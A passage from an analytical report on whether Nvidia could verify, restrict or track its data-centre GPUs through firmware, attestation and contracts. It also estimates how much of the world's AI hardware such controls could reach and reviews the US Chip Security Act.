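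CSET suggests that BIS first let each company choose its own verification method, so that the industry can test several, and then either require the best ones or keep the choice open. Nvidia's requirement could serve as one such test, particularly if outsiders could try to deceive the service and publish what they found.

A third party could run the servers and still depend on Nvidia for the identity check. Intel's Trust Authority can verify a GPU's evidence on its own equipment, but it gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. An operator certified by BIS would probably need the same information to decide whether a GPU is genuine.

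## Whether Nvidia could restrict hardware it has already sold

Fleet Intelligence only reads information, so making neoclouds install it would help Nvidia find GPUs but would not slow them down. To restrict GPUs that customers already own, Nvidia would have to change their firmware. Four conditions must hold for that to work:

1. Nvidia writes the restriction and signs the firmware that contains it.
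2. The operator installs that firmware.
3. The device cannot go back to an older version.
4. The GPU does not work normally without the new firmware.

Nvidia fully controls only the writing and signing of firmware. Operators decide what to install, Nvidia's manuals explain how to return to older firmware on several products, and GPUs now in service work well with the firmware they have.

### What the signature gives Nvidia

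Nvidia GPUs contain small processors that run Nvidia's firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes one family of them. Firmware running in their most trusted mode can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks that firmware's signature at start-up. The same documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* says that on newer GPUs, a security processor verifies one piece of firmware, which then authenticates and launches the firmware that manages the GPU.

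Both pages cover Nova, an open-source driver that Linux developers are writing for Nvidia GPUs. Nova still has to load Nvidia's signed firmware, so an operator with excellent programmers could replace Nvidia's driver but could not remove a limit inside the firmware. Nvidia's ConnectX network adapters have a similar check. According to Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update*, they accept only "officially approved versions", whether an update arrives from the server, the network or a BMC.

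Nvidia would still have to write the restriction. The simplest restriction would lock an existing limit, such as maximum power, at a low value, which would slow all heavy work on the GPU. Slowing only one kind of work, such as training large models, would be much harder, because the firmware would have to detect that work from the chip's calculations and memory traffic.

### Why an operator can decline

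According to Nvidia's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, new firmware reaches a DGX B300 only if the operator downloads and installs it. The GPUs need firmware from Nvidia but not the latest version, so they keep running if the operator skips an update.

A GPU's VBIOS firmware is stored on the board, while the driver supplies other firmware from the server's memory each time the GPU starts. An operator who keeps an old driver can therefore normally keep the old version of that firmware. Operators tend to update drivers more often than the VBIOS, so a restriction in the driver's firmware would probably spread faster than one in the VBIOS. But reinstalling the previous driver would remove the restriction, unless the GPU blocked the old firmware.

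### Version floors

A version floor, or minimum security version, makes a device refuse old firmware even though Nvidia once signed it. Its normal purpose is to stop an intruder from undoing Nvidia's fix for a serious flaw. Without the floor, the intruder might reinstall the flawed version, whose signature is still valid, and attack through it.

Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, written for its automotive chips, describes one way to block old software. The chip stores a version number in a fuse, a tiny component that it can change only once. At start-up, the chip compares the software's version with the number in the fuse and blocks software that is too old. Because nobody can restore a blown fuse, the minimum version can be raised but not lowered. Some GPU firmware also carries a "fuse version", which helps to select the correct signature. This suggests that the GPUs have some of the same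 hardware, but does not show that Nvidia uses it to block old firmware on HGX boards.

The evidence is better for racks. Nvidia's manual for the BMC of the GB200 switch tray explains how to look up the lowest firmware security version that the tray will accept. The BMC, the CPU, the FPGA and the two switch chips each have such a minimum. The same interface has commands to raise the minimum and to revoke signing keys, which would make the tray reject firmware signed with those keys. In the manual's example for the BMC, the minimum is 1 and 57 of the 64 numbered keys are already unusable.

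Suppose Nvidia gave its restricted firmware a security version of 2. An operator could install it and still go back to the older release until the minimum allowed version was raised from 1 to 2. After that, the tray would reject the older release, whatever password the operator had.

However, the floor rises only if the operator sends the command or Nvidia writes firmware that raises it automatically after installation. A machine that never receives the new firmware or the command stays as it is. A large operator would also normally test a release on a few machines first, and could keep it off the rest if it found an unwelcome limit.

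### What a forced update does

The ForceUpdate setting on the DGX B300 overrides a much weaker check, the server's ordinary comparison of version numbers. According to Nvidia's documentation, an administrator can turn off this comparison with one request and then install an older signed release.

Nvidia's DGX B200 guide describes the same setting in a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". The administrator turns ForceUpdate on, confirms the change, installs the chosen package and turns the setting off again. A version floor is a separate check, which the ERoT can enforce on the component it protects. Nothing in Nvidia's description of ForceUpdate suggests that it overrides a floor, so operators may be able to downgrade today but lose that ability if Nvidia raises the floor.

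The GB200 switch tray has an update command that ignores version comparisons. Nvidia's *User Interface Redfish Commands* warns operators to use it only for the BIOS, and only as a last resort. Other firmware should be updated through NVOS, partly because the switch chips' firmware has to match the driver.

### Which components still accept older firmware

The answer varies by component, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others:

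| Component | Does it accept older firmware? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPU tray, DGX H100 and H200 | Apparently yes | Published downgrade procedure for the server |
| GPU tray, DGX B200 | Apparently yes | Published downgrade procedure for the server |
| GPU tray, DGX B300 | Apparently yes | ForceUpdate setting |
| BIOS, GB200 switch tray | Yes, probably down to the floor | Update command that ignores version comparisons |
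| BMC, FPGA and switch chips, GB200 switch tray | Not below the floor; NVOS may add limits | Minimum security version |
| GPUs, CPUs and HMC, NVL72 compute tray | Unclear | No clear public statement of a floor |
| BlueField-3 | Not through one standard route in release 4.13.1 | Known issue in Nvidia's release notes |
| ConnectX adapters | Unclear | Signature check, which alone does not block old versions |

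The entries for the GPU trays are marked "apparently" because the downgrade procedures apply to the server in general, and individual chips on the tray might still have floors. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still lists its procedure alongside releases from 2026, so Nvidia has not dropped the option for older hardware.

Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* confirms that the HMC's package in an NVL72 compute tray also updates the processors and GPUs. If one component has a high minimum firmware version, it might therefore be difficult to install an old package for the others.

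A failed downgrade doesn't prove that there is a minimum allowed version. Nvidia lists the BlueField-3 limitation among its software issues and doesn't present it as a security measure. Even upgrades can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a DGX B200 with a very old VBIOS can't move directly to a recent version because their data formats are incompatible, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first.

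### Giving operators a reason to update

Bug fixes are one of the best reasons to update firmware. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a VBIOS fault that could make GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous use. A data centre without an internet connection would have the same problem, but an operator who distrusted the update could restart the machines every month instead.

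Security fixes are harder to replace. Nvidia fixed vulnerabilities in the B300's GPU tray in two firmware releases, documented in *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* and *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*. A cloud company that rents servers to strangers would be reckless to ignore such fixes for long, though an isolated laboratory that trusts its staff could more reasonably wait. The earlier release also repaired a failure in the network adapters' attestation measurements, which gave operators whose customers demand attestation another reason to install it.

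Nvidia could also release drivers that do not work with old firmware. It already ties some versions together. The August 2026 release for the B300, for example, supports only version 7.5.0 or later of DGX OS, Nvidia's operating system for these servers. A laboratory that wants the newest software would find this requirement hard to avoid, but a company that runs the same model for years could keep its existing driver.

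Certificates can create similar pressure. Since February 2026, Nvidia has signed new BlueField-3 firmware releases only under a newer Microsoft certificate authority, because the older one is approaching its end of life. Operators may have to update the server's BIOS and operating system before Secure Boot, which checks software at start-up, will let the adapter's start-up code load. The change affects operators who want new releases, but it does not give Nvidia a way to switch off an adapter with old firmware.

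Nvidia's ability to restrict hardware through warranty and support depends on who sold the machine. Operators of Nvidia's own DGX GB200 racks already need a licence for its Mission Control software to use the integrated update tool. Nvidia could also require current firmware before replacing a failed part. For servers from companies such as Dell, it would usually need the server maker to apply the same rule. The rule would have less effect as warranties ended or operators found other sources of spare parts.

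Access to future supply is probably the strongest commercial incentive for a growing company to comply. Nvidia could make new orders conditional on attestation that the buyer's existing GPUs run the required firmware. An operator whose systems are isolated from outside networks could carry signed evidence out on a drive or admit an inspector. The condition would give no commercial incentive to a buyer who did not expect to get more GPUs from Nvidia.

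Nvidia could also impose this duty directly by contract. Its standard terms apply to its sales unless the customer has signed a separate agreement. Nvidia could write a firmware requirement into a new contract, but it can't simply add one to a sale completed in 2023. Many operators bought from a server maker and may have no purchase contract with Nvidia, so binding them would take a new agreement or a law.

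| Method | Could it work on an isolated data centre? | Easiest way to resist |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers that need new firmware | Yes, if the operator wants the new drivers | Keep the old software |
| Security fixes | Partly | Accept the risk |
| Warranty and support | Yes, while the operator needs them | Repair machines independently |
| Future supply | Yes, with signed evidence or inspections | Stop buying from Nvidia |
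| Contract terms | Yes, with inspections | Break the contract and avoid detection |
| Expiring permissions | Yes, after the operator installs the firmware | Never install it |

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission would let a GPU run normally for a limited time or amount of use. If the permission were not renewed, the GPU would slow down or stop without being sent a command, so disconnecting it from the network would not help the operator avoid this.

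Renewal could also work offline. The GPU would produce a request containing its identity and a fresh nonce. The operator would take this request to the licence issuer, which would sign a permission for that GPU alone. The operator would then install the permission, and the GPU would check the signature and the nonce, so an old permission could not be reused.

Nvidia already uses a similar mechanism, the debug token, for repair and testing. An administrator can generate a token on the GB200 switch tray, download it, install a signed version and later check its status. An operator can therefore change what Nvidia hardware allows by loading a signed file onto it, although debug tokens are not operating licences.

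Time limits are harder to enforce. On the GB200 switch tray, an administrator can turn off the network clock and set the date by hand. If a GPU relied on such a clock, the operator could keep setting it back so that its permission never expired. The firmware could instead count operating hours in protected memory. A 2,000-hour permission would then last about 83 days on a GPU that ran continuously, and longer on one that was often idle.

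Operators of hardware already sold would still have to install the first firmware version that requires expiring permissions. Such permissions would therefore do little against someone who already had smuggled GPUs and never updated them. They could do more against later diversion. If an honest neocloud installed the firmware, raised the version floor to block a return to older versions, and then sold the servers, the new owner would receive GPUs that needed renewals.

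### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Nvidia has restricted its own products before. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that players struggled to find them. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that was meant to detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed, or hash rate, by about half, while letting games run at full speed. Nvidia also introduced separate cards for miners.

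The limiter relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which Nvidia said would prevent anyone from removing it. In March, however, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060 systems without anyone having to break the signature check. The company said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development. It withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies.

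In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. It also made new RTX 3060 cards require a later driver, so the leaked driver would not work with them. Nvidia said the reduced hash rate would not apply to cards customers had already bought. LHR is therefore a precedent for restricting hardware through firmware and drivers, but not for adding such a restriction after sale.

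By August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner could partly bypass the limiter, recovering about 70% of a restricted card's normal mining rate. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter. That May, NBMiner and the mining company NiceHash released software that restored the full rate on most LHR cards.

The restriction lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. The next month, users found that a new Nvidia driver no longer limited the hash rate. The limiter had lasted about 20 months and made many cards less attractive to miners for part of that time. Its effect on card supplies is hard to separate from the effects of crypto prices and production.

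### What carries over to data-centre boards

The leaked driver shows a weakness in any restriction that depends on signatures. A signature proves that Nvidia approved the software, even if the approval was a mistake. Debug tokens create a similar risk on data-centre hardware because they let engineers bypass some protections to find faults. Nvidia's *Operational Security Requirements* tells operators to remove a token after use and reset the memory of the BMC, HMC and CPU, but a company trying to evade a restriction might skip both steps.

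After a mistaken release, Nvidia could limit the damage by issuing a fix with a version floor, which would make updated devices refuse the bad version. This would not affect devices whose operators declined the update. In 2021 Nvidia solved this problem for new RTX 3060 cards by changing them before sale, which it cannot do for boards already in data centres.

AI training would probably be even harder to detect than mining was. Ethereum mining used a known algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory use, and miners still found ways to disguise or alter it. AI developers change their methods constantly, and training has much in common with other heavy calculations. A general limit on power or on the number of linked GPUs would not require detecting training, but it would also slow legitimate work.

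Data-centre operators are easier to supervise than gamers and small-scale miners. There are fewer of them, they buy expensive machines in bulk, and many want support and future supplies. Attestation can also reveal which firmware a newer GPU runs. But a laboratory with thousands of restricted GPUs could fund a far more determined attack on the restrictions than most miners could.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

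In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement against building remote controls into GPUs. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. The statement followed questions from a Chinese regulator and appeared in English and Chinese. It also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that would track or disable GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported.

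In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Reber mainly argues that a switch for the authorities would also be a target for attackers. One flaw could expose every GPU that had the switch, including those in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. Reber also argues that customers abroad would lose trust in American technology, and that the law should make companies fix vulnerabilities instead of creating them.

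The historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the plan failed. Reber contrasts such designs with software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent", and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

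Nvidia repeated the point when it described its monitoring software that December. It said no feature in its GPUs lets Nvidia or a remote actor disable them, according to a Reuters report that Mujtaba quotes in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. The public manuals are consistent with this claim, since they describe no command that Nvidia could send on its own.

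A supporter of restrictions could reply that much of this argument concerns secret or remote controls. Nvidia could publish exactly what a restriction does, limit it to slowing certain data-centre GPUs, and provide no way to send remote commands. Independent auditors could read the source code, build the firmware themselves and check that it matched the version Nvidia had signed. Attestation could then confirm that a GPU was running the audited version. A restriction confined to HGX boards and NVL72 racks would also not affect the GPUs in cars and medical scanners.

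This reply answers the objection to secrecy better than it answers the objection to central control. The Clipper Chip was not a secret, and public scrutiny revealed its flaws but did not fix them. Clipper gave the government access to private communications, which a limit on GPU speed would not. But a mistake in a disclosed limit could still slow thousands of honest customers' machines at once. Some of that danger exists already, because anyone who stole Nvidia's signing keys might be able to write harmful firmware. A restriction would add code that could fail, and it would give attackers another reason to want the keys.

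Consent is harder to establish for hardware already sold. With LHR, Nvidia labelled most of the restricted cards, so buyers could factor the limit into what they paid. A retrofit would take away performance that the operator had already bought. The operator might agree in exchange for new GPUs or an export licence, but if a law required the update, the operator could not refuse it, even if Nvidia disclosed the restriction.

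## How much of the installed base Nvidia's control could reach

New Nvidia firmware can't change how a Google chip behaves, and Fleet Intelligence can't attest an H100. The share of the world's AI accelerators that an Nvidia enforcement point could cover is therefore a product of four smaller shares:

coverage = N × B × S × P

- N is Nvidia's share of all AI accelerators.
- B is the share of Nvidia's accelerators that are on HGX boards or in NVL racks.
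- S is the share of those with the security features that the rule needs.
- P is the share of those whose operators take part.

N × B × S is the potential reach, or the hardware on which a function could work if every operator cooperated. Multiplying this by P gives the actual coverage. If all four factors were 50%, actual coverage would be only about 6%.

### Counting the world's accelerators

No public register of AI accelerators exists, so the estimate has to start from sales. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI research group Epoch AI, tracks the largest makers. It counts both chips and computing power, which it expresses in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an H20, the slow GPU Nvidia designed for China, as 0.15. These figures come from specification sheets, so real performance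 can differ.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's GPU shipments by dividing Nvidia's revenue from computing products by its GPU prices. The estimates roughly match Nvidia's disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs.

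Electricity provides another check on Epoch AI's count. Nvidia reported nearly nine gigawatts of deployed Blackwell systems by January 2026. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, and a Blackwell GPU is rated at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so nine gigawatts would correspond to about 3.5 million GPUs. Epoch AI's count would be about the same if sales continued at their October pace through January.

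The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 20.7 million chips, or 18.1 million H100-equivalents, by late 2025:

| Accelerators sold | Chips (millions) | Share of chips | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5 | 12% | 6.4 | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper and Ampere | 6.9 | 34% | 5.0 | 27% |
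| Google TPU | 5.7 | 27% | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 | 17% | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 4% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 6% | 0.7 | 4% |

The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and as late as 2024 for some other makers, and they end in slightly different months. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI is least confident in the Amazon figures.

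Nvidia made 46% of the chips in the table but supplied 63% of the computing power, so the estimate needs both measures. A regulator that wants to inspect every machine would care about the number of chips, while one worried about large training runs would care more about computing power.

### Estimating the four factors

Nvidia's share does not seem to have changed much since then. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by maker, gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. Google has since sharply increased its own supply. A reasonable range for N is 60% to 65% by computing power and 45% to 50% by number of chips. The range for chips extends to 50% because Epoch AI may have counted too many of Amazon's older chips.

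The evidence for B is mostly indirect, because Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it sells on PCIe cards. Epoch AI describes the NVL72 as "the overwhelmingly popular form factor for Blackwell". Peddie reports in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* that Nvidia was delivering more than 1,000 racks a week, apparently in late 2025. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is about 940,000 GPUs a quarter, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Blackwell sales in the third quarter of 2025. The rack figure may be too high or date from after that quarter, but it also suggests that most Blackwell GPUs go into racks. Many of the others are on HGX boards.

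Cards were probably more common in earlier generations. Epoch AI leaves out the L40, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia sells only as a card, because it found little information on sales. A range of 80% to 95% for B allows for these gaps, but it is an assumption.

The share of the installed base that Nvidia's control could reach depends on the rule. If the rule requires attestation through Fleet Intelligence, only Blackwell and later GPUs qualify. By October 2025, these made up 27% of the GPUs Nvidia had sold since 2022 and 56% of their combined computing power.

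Those shares are out of date, because nearly everything Nvidia has sold since then is Blackwell or newer. Total computing power grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to the Epoch AI chip sales data used in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The quarterly figures imply about 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so the total a year later would be about 33 million. If Nvidia's share was still 60% to 65%, it had sold 20 or 21 million of these, about nine million more than by October 2025. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is about 3.6 million GPUs.

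Nvidia would then have sold about 13 million data-centre GPUs by mid-2026, and Blackwell would make up about 47% of them by number and 75% by computing power. Using Nvidia's own Blackwell count instead of Epoch AI's would raise both shares slightly, so the range for S is 45% to 50% by number and 75% to 80% by computing power.

P is the hardest factor to predict because it depends on future decisions by operators and governments. Nvidia's announced requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the US. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they own a similar share of the hardware outside the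 US and China, other operators there have about 5% of the world's computing power. Even if all of that were Nvidia hardware, it would be only about 8% of Nvidia's installed base. Some of it belongs to universities, governments and ordinary companies rather than neoclouds, so the low case sets P at 5%.

In the high case, laws or supply conditions bring in almost every operator that Nvidia and allied governments can influence. P is 90%, and the remaining 10% covers isolated sites, diverted machines and operators that refuse.

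### Low and high cases

| | Chips, low | Chips, high | Computing power, low | Computing power, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share (N) | 45% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| On HGX boards or in NVL racks (B) | 80% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Attestation available (S) | 45% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Potential reach (N × B × S) | 16% | 24% | 36% | 49% |
| Operators take part (P) | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Coverage | 0.8% | 21% | 1.8% | 44% |

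Nvidia could attest between a third and a half of the world's AI computing power, but only a sixth to a quarter of its AI chips. Most of the gap between the low and high coverage comes from participation (P), whose low and high values differ by a factor of 18, while those for N differ by about a tenth.

P could rise quickly because a few companies own most of the hardware. Nvidia would have to apply its requirement to dozens of neoclouds in many countries to cover a few percent of its GPUs, while agreements with four or five American companies could cover more than half. However, those companies can also most easily insist on their own controllers and designs.

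A rule can still be useful at low coverage. If its purpose is to catch smuggling through Southeast Asia, enrolling the neoclouds that operate there would help a lot despite their 5% share, while enrolling Microsoft's data centres in Iowa would add little. A rule about training the most powerful models would need to focus on data centres like Microsoft's instead.

Adding Hopper to the attestation service would raise S to about 92% by number of chips, because only the Ampere generation would be missing. Potential reach would then be 33% to 44% of chips and 47% to 61% of computing power. Hopper GPUs can already sign the necessary evidence, so Nvidia could probably make this change in software.

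The formula also changes with the function. Attestation does not require an HGX board, so a rule that relied only on attestation could drop B and include PCIe cards too. For a restriction in signed firmware, S could be close to 100%, since Hopper GPUs also reject firmware without Nvidia's signature. But P would probably be much lower, because operators would have to install firmware that made their own hardware less useful.

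### How many GPUs Nvidia has enrolled

Fleet Intelligence had more than 100,000 GPUs at the end of November 2026, about 0.8% of the 13 million that Nvidia had sold by mid-2026. The share in November was probably nearer 0.6% or 0.7%, since Nvidia sold many more GPUs over the summer and autumn.

The 100,000 GPUs that operators enrolled would make up about 1.2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold if they were all B300s, or about 0.5% if they were all H100s. The 100,000 figure includes GPUs that the service only monitors, so fewer may have had their identity verified.

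Nvidia says it runs "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. That appears to be more than all the GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, though Nvidia has not said whether the Fleet Intelligence total includes them. Nvidia rents much of this hardware back from the cloud companies that bought it. It could presumably enrol machines it operates without persuading anyone else.

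The service is only a few months old, and large operators often have their own monitoring tools, so low enrolment does not show that operators reject the service. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the service is free even to cloud tenants. The requirement for neoclouds will be a better test, since enrolment should rise by hundreds of thousands if they comply.

### The hardware outside Nvidia's reach

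Other companies' chips are the largest gap in Nvidia's reach, making up more than half of all accelerators and 35% to 40% of computing power. Nvidia has no signing key, controller or attestation service for them. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own TPUs.

The gap that TPUs leave in Nvidia's reach is growing. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* puts their combined computing power at two million H100-equivalents. That is almost two-thirds as much as all the TPUs in Epoch AI's count up to late 2025. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* puts Google's planned output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Google also supplies TPUs to outside customers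 such as Anthropic, so a leading AI developer can do much of its work on hardware that Nvidia could not restrict.

Amazon and AMD chips leave smaller gaps. An American regulator could try to close all three gaps by asking each company for a similar function. The regulator would then need several technical systems, but the companies would all be under US law.

Huawei's chips are few but harder to cover. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. No US law or Nvidia supply condition could make Huawei or its customers cooperate. A restriction that made Nvidia's products less attractive in China would give customers there another reason to buy from Huawei.

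Older Nvidia GPUs are the next largest gap, because Fleet Intelligence cannot attest the Hopper and Ampere generations. Those generations include about 1.7 million A800, H800 and H20 GPUs that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. These China-market GPUs were 18% of the Nvidia GPUs sold by October 2025 but about 3% of the computing power. Most of their owners are outside US jurisdiction and unlikely to volunteer.

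PCIe cards have no HMC or NVLink switches, so a restriction placed in either would miss them. A restriction in the GPU's own firmware could cover them.

Data centres with no outside connection are a gap of unknown size. The Fleet Intelligence agent is of little use in them because it sends its data to Nvidia's cloud. Military and intelligence agencies run such sites, as do some companies with valuable secrets. An isolated site might be lawful, and governments would probably exempt many of their own.

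Export regulators most want to find diverted machines, but the estimate can't reliably include them because, as CSET found, nobody knows how many there are. Smugglers often move complete servers, since a GPU module from an HGX server is of little use without a baseboard. The HMC, the security chips and the GPU's signing key therefore travel with the machine, and it would pass attestation in its new location. The person who receives it also becomes its administrator and has a strong reason not to enrol it.

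A diverted B300 server passes the first three factors in the coverage formula but fails the last. Better hardware would change that only if it made the GPU stop working when its permission was not renewed.

### How fast new hardware replaces the old

How soon a function built into new products would cover a large share of the installed base depends on how fast sales grow.

You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales double every nine months, the rate of sales at time *t*, counted in months from today, is proportional to 2^(*t*/9). Adding up all past sales gives a finite total, because each earlier nine-month period contributed half as much as the one after it. The share of that total from the last *T* months is:

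share = 1 − 2^(−*T*/9)

For 18 months the exponent is −2, so the share is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

| Months since the new function first shipped | Share of all computing power sold that is newer |
|---|---|
| 6 | 37% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | 60% |
| 18 | 75% |
| 24 | 84% |
| 36 | 94% |

The formula predicts that 60% of all computing power at any moment is less than a year old, which is close to the 62% that the 2.6-fold growth up to mid-2026 implies.

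Applying it to the future requires several assumptions, mainly that sales keep doubling at the same pace. If sales doubled every 12 months, the 18-month share would be 65% instead of 75%. If they doubled every seven months, as Epoch AI estimated earlier from data going back to 2022, it would be 83%. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs began.

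The formula also counts all chips sold, including those that aren't running. New chips can wait months for a building or a power connection, which makes the newer share of the installed base smaller than the table shows. Retirements raise that share because the oldest chips are removed first. Epoch AI estimates that a GPU typically lasts three to six years, so most of those sold since 2023 are probably still in use.

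The installed base renews more slowly when measured in chips than in computing power, because each new GPU does the work of several old ones. The year to October 2025 accounted for about 66% of the computing power Nvidia had supplied since 2022, but only about 46% of the GPUs. Inspectors who had to visit machines would therefore have many old ones to check for years.

A chip generation's share of the installed base can shrink quickly. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Hopper made up 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI hardware. By October 2025, about three years after the first H100s shipped, it had fallen to roughly 41% of what Nvidia had sold since 2022.

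### A retrofit or a way to cover future sales?

If every HGX board and NVL rack sold from today carried a new restriction in firmware that the operator could not roll back to an older version, these products would hold about 36% to 46% of all computing power sold after 18 months (75% multiplied by N and B). After three years they would hold 45% to 58%. The operator would not have to install anything, so P would depend mainly on how many operators found a way around the restriction.

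Retrofitting the same restriction could in theory affect a similar share immediately, but almost none of it without the operators' consent, so Nvidia's boards are mainly a way to restrict future sales. Attestation is easier to retrofit because Blackwell GPUs already have the necessary keys and an operator only has to install a program that does not slow them down. Governments or Nvidia could realistically use it to verify where the newest third to half of the world's computing power is and who has it, if they can get the large operators to take part.

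Waiting for renewal also leaves the old hardware in place. Its share of the total falls because the total grows. Apart from retirements, the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 will still exist in 18 months, and 1% of them would match about 1,800 NVL72 racks of Blackwell GPUs. A government could tolerate a leftover of that size if it wanted to slow the average growth of AI, but not if it wanted to prevent a single dangerous training run.

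## What the US and Chinese governments have asked of Nvidia

Operators choose whether to take part in Nvidia's checks, but a government can override their choice by law. The US government wants to know where exported AI chips are and who is using them. The Chinese government has demanded assurance that nobody abroad can track chips in China or switch them off.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

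The Chip Security Act is a US bill against chip smuggling that has gone through several versions since May 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version proposed in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the product has gone illegally to China or another "destination of concern".

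The bill covers AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them. That would include HGX boards, the servers built around them, NVL72 racks and the more powerful GPUs on PCIe cards. The bill excludes CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. It also exempts all products inside the United States, and therefore most of the installed base.

Although people often describe the bill as a location-tracking law, tracking is only one of the mechanisms that Commerce could accept:

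- Periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the products are accounted for. (The bill calls these "attestations", but they are a company's assurances, not proof signed by a GPU.)
- Measuring the delay of a signal between the chip and a trusted server.
- Any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence.

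The bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Software such as Fleet Intelligence could fit within those limits, as could an inspector checking serial numbers against a list.

The list of acceptable mechanisms includes "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that these need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could move hardware before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but nuclear inspectors do rely on short-notice visits for this reason.

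### Chips already sold, and who would have to comply

The requirement would apply when a product moves or changes hands. A neocloud in Singapore that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 would not have to add anything as long as it kept them. If it sold them to a company in Malaysia, or to another company in Singapore, the GPUs would need a mechanism. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest H100s, so the seller would probably have to arrange inspections or find another tool.

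A separate power in the bill would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered product "that has been exported", and the text sets no earliest export date. Commerce could therefore ask the Singapore neocloud where its H100s were even if the company had no plans to sell them.

The bill does not name one company that must add the mechanism. It leaves Commerce to clarify which "categories of persons" have to comply. Its other clauses narrow the possibilities:

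| Role | Example | Likely position under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabricator | TSMC | Exempt, unless it also designs the product |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | Not exempt; Commerce could demand information from it |
| Server maker | Dell | Not exempt as a designer and seller of covered computers |
| Exporter or reseller | A distributor in Singapore | Probably has to ensure that a mechanism is in place before shipping |
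| Operator | A neocloud in Malaysia | May have to run software, admit inspectors or supply information |

The legal duty would fall most naturally on the exporter, because a breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exporting sensitive goods. But a distributor cannot write software that makes a GPU sign a message. If Commerce chose signal delay over inspections, exporters would depend on Nvidia to supply that software, even if the law did not explicitly require Nvidia to do so.

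Commerce could also require companies to tell BIS, its export-control agency, when a mechanism could not confirm that a product was still where it should be, or when someone appeared to have tampered with it. Companies would first have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism, which allows for servers that stop responding for innocent reasons.

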